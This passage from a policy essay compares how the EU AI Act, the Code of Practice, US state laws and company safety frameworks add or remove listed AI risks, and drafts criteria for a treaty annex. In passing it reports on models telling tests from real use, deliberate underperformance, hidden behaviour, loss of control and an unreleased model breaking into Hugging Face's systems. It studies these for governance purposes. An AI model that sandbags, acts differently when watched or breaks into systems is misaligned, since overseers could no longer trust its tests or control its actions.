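The Commission may also have to wait to use this power on Annex III. The 2026 regulation postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, which now applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. On a plain reading, the Commission can't add debt collection until then, although it already has to review the list every year.

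### What the first yearly review found

The Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026. It proposed no change to Annex III and identified one potential gap in Article 5.

The Commission asked member states about the lists through the AI Board, which brings their representatives together, and most of those present saw no need for changes. Its public consultation in mid-2025 drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents suggested new bans, and around 20% suggested changes to Annex III. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the lists, so these figures are weak evidence that most respondents approved of them.

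The Commission then examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had collected between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from news reports. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 bans or perhaps should ban. The descriptions were often too short to classify an incident properly, and many incidents happened outside Europe.

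Member states argued that it was too early to change the lists because authorities had barely begun to apply the rules. That is a fair reason to wait before judging whether a ban works, but a weaker reason not to add a use to Annex III. Additions under Article 7 depend on how much harm a system can do, and incidents can provide evidence of that before any authority enforces the Act. Since the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, waiting for experience with them could delay serious changes to Annex III until close to the end of the decade.

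Chatbots that offer emotional support show where the list is too rigid. A member state and several other respondents wanted the Commission to treat them as high-risk. Some already fall under the rules for medical devices, and the worst may fall under Article 5, but the Commission found that most of the others don't fit any use in Annex III. They don't clearly fit any of its eight areas either, so if evidence of harm grew, the Commission might have to ask for new legislation instead of using a delegated act.

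The potential gap in Article 5 concerned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulating or exploiting people couldn't cover these systems, because they don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

### The 2026 amendment

Parliament and Council closed that gap seven weeks later, on 8 July 2026, by adopting a regulation that bans putting these systems on the market if they are intended to make such material. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

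Seven weeks understates how long the process took, because the legislators added the bans to a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The regulation entered into force about eight months after that proposal. This is still fast for EU legislation, and not much slower than a delegated act once drafting and a full six-month objection period are included.

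| What the 2026 regulation changed | Could a delegated act have done it? |
|---|---|
| Added the two bans to Article 5 | No, only legislation can change Article 5 |
| Delayed the Annex III rules from August 2026 to December 2027 | No, the dates are in the main text |
| Moved machinery to a different section of Annex I, which lists product safety laws | No, the Commission has no power to change Annex I |
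| Narrowed the definition of a "safety component" | No, the definition is in the main text |
| Created Annex XIV, a list of AI types for bodies that certify systems | No, but the Commission can now update it by delegated act |

The regulation did not change the entries in Annex III. Every change in the table needed legislation, so the table offers little evidence for or against a simpler procedure. The machinery change shows that putting a list in an annex doesn't by itself make it easy to change. Annex I looks like Annex III, but the Act doesn't let the Commission amend it, and moving one law between its two sections took a vote of Parliament and Council.

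The bill also shows the risk of reopening a text. The same regulation that added two bans delayed the rules for every use in Annex III by sixteen months. The rules were delayed because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities, but anyone who wanted the bans quickly had to accept the delay too. If prohibited practices had been listed in an annex, legislators could have considered the bans alone.

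There is a good reason not to let the Commission amend Article 5. A ban removes a product from the market, and the Act's bans raise questions about policing and free expression that elected legislators should settle. The drawback is that a new ban depends on political attention. Sexual deepfakes attracted plenty, and a suitable bill was already under negotiation, but a less visible harm might wait years for both the attention and a bill.

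### Which models pose systemic risk

For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the Act's requirements depend first on whether a model poses systemic risk. Providers of models that do must assess and reduce the risks, while other providers mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the capabilities needed for this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days.

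The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks. It uses the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the European Union's AI Act, which include the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, how many people use it, and which tools it can operate. Providers can contest a classification, but they have to show that their model doesn't present systemic risks.

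The Commission can change both the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. It "shall" update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is only "empowered" to update the criteria. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads "shall" as a statutory duty. The duty has no deadline, and the Commission judges when an update is necessary.

In February 2026 the news service MLex reported on an internal Commission note that ranked this work. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises the report, the note gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and put the systemic-risk criteria among the lower priorities. It wasn't clear whether the lower priorities would wait until after 2026. The ranking fits the wording of the Act, which says the Commission "shall" update the threshold but is "empowered"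 to update the criteria.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The official text as amended in July 2026 still had the same figure.

Critics who call the threshold outdated may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, which suggests raising it as training runs grow. But developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained below the threshold may now match one that was above it in 2023. That suggests lowering the threshold, or relying less on computing power.

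Raising the threshold would be a form of down-listing. A model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations doesn't become safer because larger models appear, yet its provider could be freed from its duties without anyone examining the model. A reasonable argument for a higher threshold is that most older models have proved tolerable and regulators should focus on new ones. But that argument is about risk, and the Commission would do better to check it against the models concerned than to assume it. The Commission could also keep individual models under the rules by designating them.

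### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, and the panel had first met by the time enforcement began in August. It advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can then investigate or designate the model without a vote by governments. Under the European Union's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

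This could be quick for the same reasons that emergency declarations by WHO's Director-General can be. One institution decides, and the decision affects a single product. But the Commission can decline to act on an alert, and it may be reluctant to act if the provider is a large American company and trade relations are tense.

The experts' alerts concern individual models, while a treaty's assessment panel judges entries on a list. If the experts concluded that groups of AI agents were dangerous whichever company made them, an alert about one model would be an awkward way to act on that conclusion. They could publish advice, but they have no formal power to propose adding a use to Annex III or naming a new risk. The OPCW's Director-General was in a similar position over the Novichok agents.

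### The named systemic risks

The AI Act defines systemic risk only in general terms. The list of such risks is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025 after consulting companies, governments and campaigners. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must also look for other risks by using research, incident reports and other information to list potential ones, then deciding which are systemic. They must review their risk management frameworks at least once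 a year, or sooner after a serious incident.

The arrangement closely resembles the International Health Regulations, under which governments must always report a few named diseases and apply four questions to everything else. The strength of both is that they cover threats nobody has named. A company that signed the Code can't ignore collusion between AI agents just because it is unnamed, as a developer could under the invented treaty. Both also share a weakness, because those who answer the questions may prefer a particular answer. A company that decides a new risk isn't systemic avoids the cost of tests and safeguards.

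The Code's named list is legally the easiest to change, because no legislature has to vote on it. The 2026 regulation made the Code even less formal by removing the Commission's power to approve it through a legal act. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. The European Union justifies this change in the preamble by noting that such codes have limited legal effect.

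The Code is weaker than an annex because adding a risk to it, such as multi-agent risk, would bind only companies that accepted the new version. The Act also sets no criteria for adding a named risk and no fixed deadline for reconsidering the four already named. A company that disliked an addition could leave the Code, but it would still have a general duty under the Act to reduce systemic risks and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own methods were good enough.

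The AI Office has been able to enforce that duty, along with the other rules for general-purpose models, since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the four named risks among its examples of systemic risk and adds threats to fundamental rights. The Commission also opened a channel for staff to report violations securely, which could bring in evidence about risks that companies left out of their inventories.

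### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by its scale and its cause. The risk must be that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

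- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. The causes are almost the same as the three entries in the invented treaty, and the law has the same gap. If trading agents from several companies set off a market crash, the losses could exceed $1 billion without any agent attacking a computer, committing one of the named crimes or escaping control. No single developer would have had to plan for it. Because the harm must come from one incident, the law also excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as the effects of mass manipulation.

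From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not require a review of the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the dangers those developers' duties concern. The Commission's priorities of February 2026 have a similar bias, probably because a computing threshold is obviously going out of date, while a list of dangers can look complete until something not on it happens.

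New York's RAISE Act began with a different definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring much of it into line with California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law, SB 315. All three states define the harm in the statute, so their legislatures would ordinarily add a new cause by passing another law.

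This is less of a problem than it would be in a treaty. A state legislature can amend a law by majority vote, without 40 governments having to ratify the change, and New York amended its own law before it took effect. However, because the state laws are similar, each state is less likely to change its law alone. Companies would lobby against having to plan for a risk in Illinois that California doesn't recognise.

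### How close the law comes to a treaty annex

Annex III of the AI Act is the closest match. The Act puts the duties in its main text, sets out written criteria for the list, provides for a yearly review, and lets the Commission change an entry without reopening the rest. It goes further than most treaties by binding every member state. However, it lacks an assessment panel separate from the Commission, which makes the decisions. Without an independent finding to compare with the Commission's judgement of whether a use is risky enough, outsiders can't easily tell when the Commission has put politics ahead of the evidence. Under CITES, they can see this when members vote against their advisers.

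Annex III is also the less relevant list to compare, because it covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, while the dangers in the invented treaty come mostly from the most powerful models. For those models, EU law has an annex-like procedure for deciding who has duties, and a panel of experts who can warn about a company's model, but the list of dangers itself is in a voluntary code. For companies that take it seriously, the code's open-ended search for new risks could work better than an annex. The AI Office's first enforcement cases will show what happens when a company doesn't take it seriously.

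## What would count as grounds for adding or removing an AI risk?

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a possible source of severe harm. That July, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. The three groups had access to much the same research and reached different answers mainly because they used different criteria for listing risks.

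### The criteria already in use

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. These policies resemble list-based rules in that each company lists dangerous abilities and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises extra safeguards. Not all developers do this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight developers and lists a safety framework for only five of them.

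OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest criteria. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures before every major release, if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
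- net new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or can do nothing feasible to prevent it

Three capabilities currently pass all of OpenAI's tests: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but fail at least one test go in a lower tier called Research Categories. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.

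The Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, uses different criteria. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model. Six other features support classifying a risk as systemic but are not required, such as harm that happens quickly, sets off other risks or is hard to reverse.

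| Question | OpenAI's tracked categories | Code of Practice | Closest treaty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large must the harm be? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Significant", with no figure | Stockholm: evidence of harm, with no figure |
| Must it spread? | No | Yes, through products built on the model | Stockholm: long-range transport |
| Must it be fast or lasting? | Yes | No, but it counts in favour | Stockholm: persistence |
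| Must it come from this source? | Yes, compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes, from the most advanced models | CITES: trade must affect the species |
| Must someone be able to measure it? | Yes, before listing | Yes, after listing | Stockholm: other evidence can replace a missing figure |

Stockholm's numerical thresholds apply to properties that chemists can measure in a laboratory. Most of the AI criteria concern events that have not happened yet, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, so experts have to judge how likely a chain of steps is.

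The last row matters most. If OpenAI can't find a good test for a danger, the danger can't become a Tracked Category, however serious it is. A company decides how much to spend on developing tests, so it could keep a risk off its list by neglecting the research. OpenAI's rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can't check a model against a threshold nobody can measure. But the Code serves the same purpose by requiring signatories to define measurable levels for each named risk once it is on the list, including at least one level the model has not reached.

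### How persuasion left one list and joined two others

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion and promised a separate effort to find "unknown unknowns", meaning risks not yet on the list.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and because persuasion did not fit its criteria. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate covert influence campaigns. After the change, it no longer had to measure a model's persuasiveness before releasing it.

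OpenAI did not say which of the five tests persuasion failed, but the speed test is the most likely one. Propaganda usually works over months, and opponents can answer it. Persuasion might also fail the "net new" test, since governments ran online influence campaigns long before 2021. It might fail the severity test too, because it would take many steps for changed opinions to lead to thousands of deaths.

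Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but thought OpenAI should at least have kept it as a Research Category. This is a strong objection because OpenAI put nuclear weapons in that category when it could not study them properly, and persuasion seems to fit the category's definition just as well.

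OpenAI also introduced the five tests in the same document that removed persuasion. Its staff knew which category was at stake, so they were not behind Gehring's veil of ignorance. There is no evidence that they chose the tests to remove persuasion, and they drew partly on criteria that Meta had published. But nobody outside the company checked. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, advises on the framework, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions under the oversight of a board committee.

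Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that it built on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this threshold exploratory. It says that the harm would develop more slowly than others on the list and that society could defend itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore mostly agree on the facts. Google DeepMind uses the slower pace as a reason not to impose very expensive security on such models, whereas under OpenAI's speed test the same pace is a reason not to track the capability at all.

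The Code's drafters define manipulation to include distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. They count damage to democracy and fundamental rights as harm, and they didn't require the harm to be fast or deadly. Their case is weakest on the first essential test, which is whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

### What the persuasion experiments found

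In a 2025 study, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people were. When it had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that were not tied.

Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion in real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for one candidate. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of political advertising in the two previous elections. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points.

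Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using personal details to tailor the messages and using larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

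Together these studies are good evidence that current models can change what people say they believe. They are much weaker evidence of severe harm, because the participants had agreed to a conversation that most voters would never start. If 5% of voters had such a conversation and each moved by four points, average support across the electorate would shift by 0.2 points, which could decide only a very close election. The experiments also didn't include the powerful decision-makers mentioned in the Code's definition.

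Manipulation arguably fails one of the Code's essential tests, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. If training and instructions matter more than size, as the results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, a propagandist could adapt a cheaper model. The drafters could reply that the largest companies' models reach the most people, but under the Code reach only counts in favour of listing a risk and cannot make up for failing an essential test.

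### Two lists in the same company

In May 2026 OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It did so because it needed a document that satisfied the EU Code and California's law, and it did not cite new evidence. Its Preparedness Framework still leaves out persuasion.

OpenAI published three risk tiers for each of the other dangers and none for manipulation. It said that its approach was still exploratory and that monitoring after release would probably work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for covert influence campaigns, since investigators find them by looking at patterns across many accounts, which a test on a single conversation can't show. But monitors could still learn from a test before release whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

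The Code also lets signatories replace tiers with other criteria only for risks it doesn't name. Manipulation is a named risk, so OpenAI apparently has to give the AI Office a set of tiers for it. The published document is a summary, and the full version may contain them. If it doesn't, OpenAI has accepted manipulation as a named risk without accepting the duty to set tiers for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with California's law, covers manipulation. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as its own view of best practice, even where that differs from the law.

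Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists four versions published between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in the first version Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that the February 2026 version was a substantial rewrite. A company can revise its rules faster than any treaty body can, but it can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

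Google DeepMind has kept a single document. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It created one level for weapons and one for models that can hide what they are doing, but none for manipulation. This is odd, because manipulation is a slow-moving harm with an exploratory threshold, and a lower tier would suit it better than the severe tier does.

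*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, welcomes the lower tier but calls the threshold for hidden behaviour vague and finds little outside accountability. It also tentatively praises the company for not writing a separate compliance framework. A single list is easier for outsiders to follow, but two lists let anyone see which entries a company added only because the law required them.

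### Why AI evidence is harder to use

The pesticide chlorpyrifos breaks down at the same rate under the same conditions, whoever measures it, but an AI model's measured ability depends on its tools, its instructions and its scaffolding (the software that lets it plan, remember and act). OpenAI therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound on what people could get a model to do.

OpenAI's tests of a model called Astra show how quickly a finding can change. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding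 each step. A panel that finished its review in early August would have recorded only that Astra might have reached the threshold.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't prove that it is dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be no use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs do better with a model's help.

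Righetti's argument conflicts with OpenAI's view that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, since a model that fails today might pass next month with better tools. Both can be right only if the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would. A panel should therefore give little weight to a model's failure on a test unless it knows how hard the testers tried. The Code requires signatories to try hard enough to get at least as much out of the model as likely misusers could.

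Tests also become less useful once models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. At that pace, the exercises would stop being informative within months. If a treaty's criteria included a pass mark on a particular test, the parties would have to keep amending them.

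Training compute is easier to measure, but a fixed threshold such as the EU's covers different kinds of models over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, developers could match a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> calculations with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the EU's threshold. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

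Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for AI treaties suggest compute thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would have governments review the threshold every year, and two researchers suggest reviewing it every couple of months. A compute threshold can help identify models that deserve a closer look, but it is very little help in deciding which harms belong on a list.

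Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In an experiment that Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in 2025, models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would tell which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This ability doesn't prove that models behave differently in tests, but it makes their good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

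When OpenAI suspects a model is deliberately underperforming, it tries to find a way around this or assumes the highest ability the model might plausibly have. This is also the right approach for a panel, especially on loss of control, because a model that can hide its abilities could get the same score as one that lacks them.

### Harms, capabilities and models

Much of the confusion over evidence comes from putting harms, capabilities and models on one list. "Cyberattacks" is a kind of harm, "finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance" is a capability, and Astra is a model.

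| What the list names | Evidence that can support an entry | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of harm | Incidents, experiments on any capable model, and a well-supported account of how the harm would happen | Years |
| A capability threshold | Demanding tests of several models with good tools | Until the tests saturate or defences change |
| A model | Tests of that model with stated tools | Until someone changes the model or finds better tools |

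If even one model succeeds at a dangerous task in a test, the result can help justify listing that kind of harm, because it shows that AI can do something dangerous. But if a model fails every cyberattack test, its developer may deserve lighter duties, but that is no reason to take cyberattacks off the list, because a competitor's model might soon succeed.

Thresholds also become outdated faster than harms do. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

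OpenAI's existing rule for a Critical model was to halt development until it had worked out suitable safeguards. In practice, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and tightened its monitoring. It needed new thresholds and safeguards, but it didn't need to reconsider whether cyberattacks belonged on its list.

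A treaty annex would therefore do best to list kinds of harm, which change slowly enough for governments' slow decision-making to keep up. The panel could keep the capability thresholds in guidance that it updates without a vote, much as the Stockholm committee does with its indicative lists of PFAS, and a regulator could designate individual models.

Keeping the three apart also helps in assessing developers' common argument that their safeguards can depend on what others have released. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. The argument may be fair for one more model, whose release might add little danger, but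 it can't justify removing the harm from the list, because wider access to the capability has made the harm more likely.

### Why counting mentions is a weak criterion

Research taxonomies may offer a ready-made way to revise a list. To build the AI Risk Repository database, Slattery and colleagues sorted each risk they found into an existing taxonomy and changed the categories when something didn't fit. The first version had 23 subdomains. In 2025 they added a 24th, for multi-agent risks, so researchers can add a category within months of a new literature appearing.

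But they added it because people were writing about the subject. That is the right reason to add a risk to a database of what people write, but a poor reason to impose duties on companies, since an old worry can collect many mentions just because each new framework copies the last.

Only about five of the repository's 74 documents (7%) mention multi-agent risks. If five more research groups published frameworks repeating the point, the share would rise to almost 13% without any new experiments. If mentions determined what went on the list, a company or campaign group could produce that many documents in a year.

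Taxonomies that draw on official policies have an extra problem. In a 2024 study, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compiled 314 risk categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Their taxonomy helps show where the rules differ, but regulators who added its most common categories would be copying one another and the companies they regulate.

A rise in mentions can still be a good reason to start a review. Mentions are easy to monitor, and a rise could alert the panel to a new risk before any government has an interest in proposing it. The panel would then have to look for evidence that the harm can happen.

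### A draft set of criteria

The criteria below are for adding a kind of harm to Annex 1 of the invented AI treaty. A harm that meets the first three would go into Part B, the monitoring tier, and one that meets all four would go into Part A.

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Route:** experts can describe how AI would contribute to the harm, step by step | A real incident, or experiments in which the hardest steps worked | Independent teams with current models and tools fail at an essential step, or a defence blocks it in practice |
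| **AI's contribution:** AI makes the harm materially easier, larger or more likely | A controlled trial of people with and without AI, or an incident that investigators trace to AI | Repeated trials with the strongest available models show no real advantage |
| **Scale:** the harm could plausibly exceed 50 deaths, $1 billion in damage, or comparable damage to elections or basic rights | Incident data or a published model of the harm, counting slow damage as well as single events | Several years of wide use and reliable reporting, with total harm far below these levels |
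| **Speed or permanence:** the harm would outrun the response, or people couldn't undo it | Incidents or exercises in which authorities reacted too late, or damage that nobody could repair | Authorities repeatedly stop or repair real cases in time |

The first, second and fourth criteria come largely from OpenAI. The third uses California's figures but omits its condition that the harm come from a single incident. The reference to elections and rights follows the Code. The draft leaves out the Code's test that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, because the persuasion experiments suggest that a serious harm may not be limited to those models.

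Measurability is not one of the grounds either. If developers have no good test for a listed harm, they should have to assume that their most capable models could cause it, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as Critical before it was sure. This rule gives companies a reason to pay for better tests, whereas a measurability criterion rewards them for having none. The rule could also burden developers of harmless models, so the panel would need to publish acceptable tests as soon as researchers produced them.

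Evidence for removing a risk should meet a higher standard where a mistake would be hard to undo, for the reasons that apply to whales. Neither a clean result on a saturated test nor good behaviour from a model that could tell it was being tested should count. Otherwise, a harm might come off the list only because the tests had got worse.

Cyberattacks would clearly belong in Part A. An AI model has already broken into a real company's systems, Astra can find and exploit flaws with little human help, and attacks without AI have caused billions of dollars in damage within days.

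Manipulation is harder to decide. Lin and colleagues provide good evidence that AI contributes to the risk, though comparing it with human canvassers would be fairer than comparing it with advertisements. Their experiment also supports one step of the route, since the conversations changed people's preferences. The untested step is for a campaign to get enough voters to have such conversations.

Scale is the hardest criterion to judge. "Comparable damage to elections" is vague, and panel members would argue over it as health officials argue over what counts as "serious". Even a shift of a fraction of a percentage point could change the result of a close election, so a panel could reasonably decide that manipulation just meets the test. Manipulation would probably fail the fourth criterion for now, because campaigns take time and opponents can respond, so it would go into Part B. A study showing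 that AI conversations moved many votes in a real campaign, too late for anyone to reply, would justify moving it to Part A. If several large studies of real campaigns found that voters ignored the chatbots or soon returned to their old opinions, that would be grounds for removing it.

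## How would a revisable list of AI systemic risks work, step by step?

Written criteria have no effect until somebody applies them by a deadline and governments act on the result. Researchers have drafted several AI treaties that members could change quickly. The procedures in most of these drafts are for revising a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, so they need adapting before they can be used to revise a list of harms.

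### The drafts so far

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, oversees a technical body that can change these thresholds. Either country can veto a change.

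The technical body also keeps a list of approved training methods, and developers may use only those methods in runs above the lower threshold. This handles unforeseen methods better than a list of dangers does, because a new method is banned until it is approved. Improvements must also wait for approval, so the approach suits a treaty meant to halt progress but not one meant to manage it.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which shares its name with a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has another version of the draft with quite different revision rules.

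| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Changing thresholds and definitions | The technical body decides, and any council member can veto | The technical secretariat decides, with a majority of the council |
| Proposing an amendment to the text | Only the council, though other members can make recommendations | Any member, if a third of the members support considering it |
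| Adopting an amendment | Consensus of the council | Acceptance by every member, or 90 days without a rejection if the council recommends it |

Under the first version, the United States and China could rewrite the duties of every other member without asking them. Under the second, the smallest member could block an amendment that everyone else wanted. Both versions make the details much easier to change than the text, as a list of harms requires.

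Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead of a ban. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and internal governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The auditors could respond to a danger nobody had listed, but they would assess it separately for each model.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Britain has a more modest plan, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 declarations aren't legally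 binding, so the Compact could not impose Article 5 of the invented treaty. Governments could still use it to agree on criteria for the list, appoint a panel and publish a first annex, and a later treaty could attach duties to that annex. By then, companies might have got used to treating the list as advice.

### What the text fixes and what the list holds

The invented treaty should keep its duties in Article 5 and add a general duty. Any developer that finds a serious risk missing from Annex 1 should have to report it and take reasonable precautions until the members decide what to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, which is why Novichok attacks were illegal before any schedule named the poison. A general duty is hard to enforce, because a company can say it found nothing, so the treaty would still need the list.

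The listing criteria and voting rules also belong in the main text. CITES members wrote proper criteria only after a dispute over ivory had nearly split the treaty. Members of the Rotterdam Convention have failed to get around a voting rule whose beneficiaries know what it protects. Figures for compute or test scores should stay out of the main text. Scher and colleagues included such figures to make their draft concrete, but ask readers to treat them as guesses.

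Annex 1 would then list kinds of harm. Those in Part A would carry full duties, and those in Part B would require only monitoring and reporting. A treaty can work without a lower tier. The Stockholm Convention's members put chlorpyrifos straight into the annex for elimination, but they needed a long list of exemptions to agree on it. The drug conventions illustrate the drawback of lacking a suitable lower tier, because WHO's experts had no lighter schedule that suited coca leaf.

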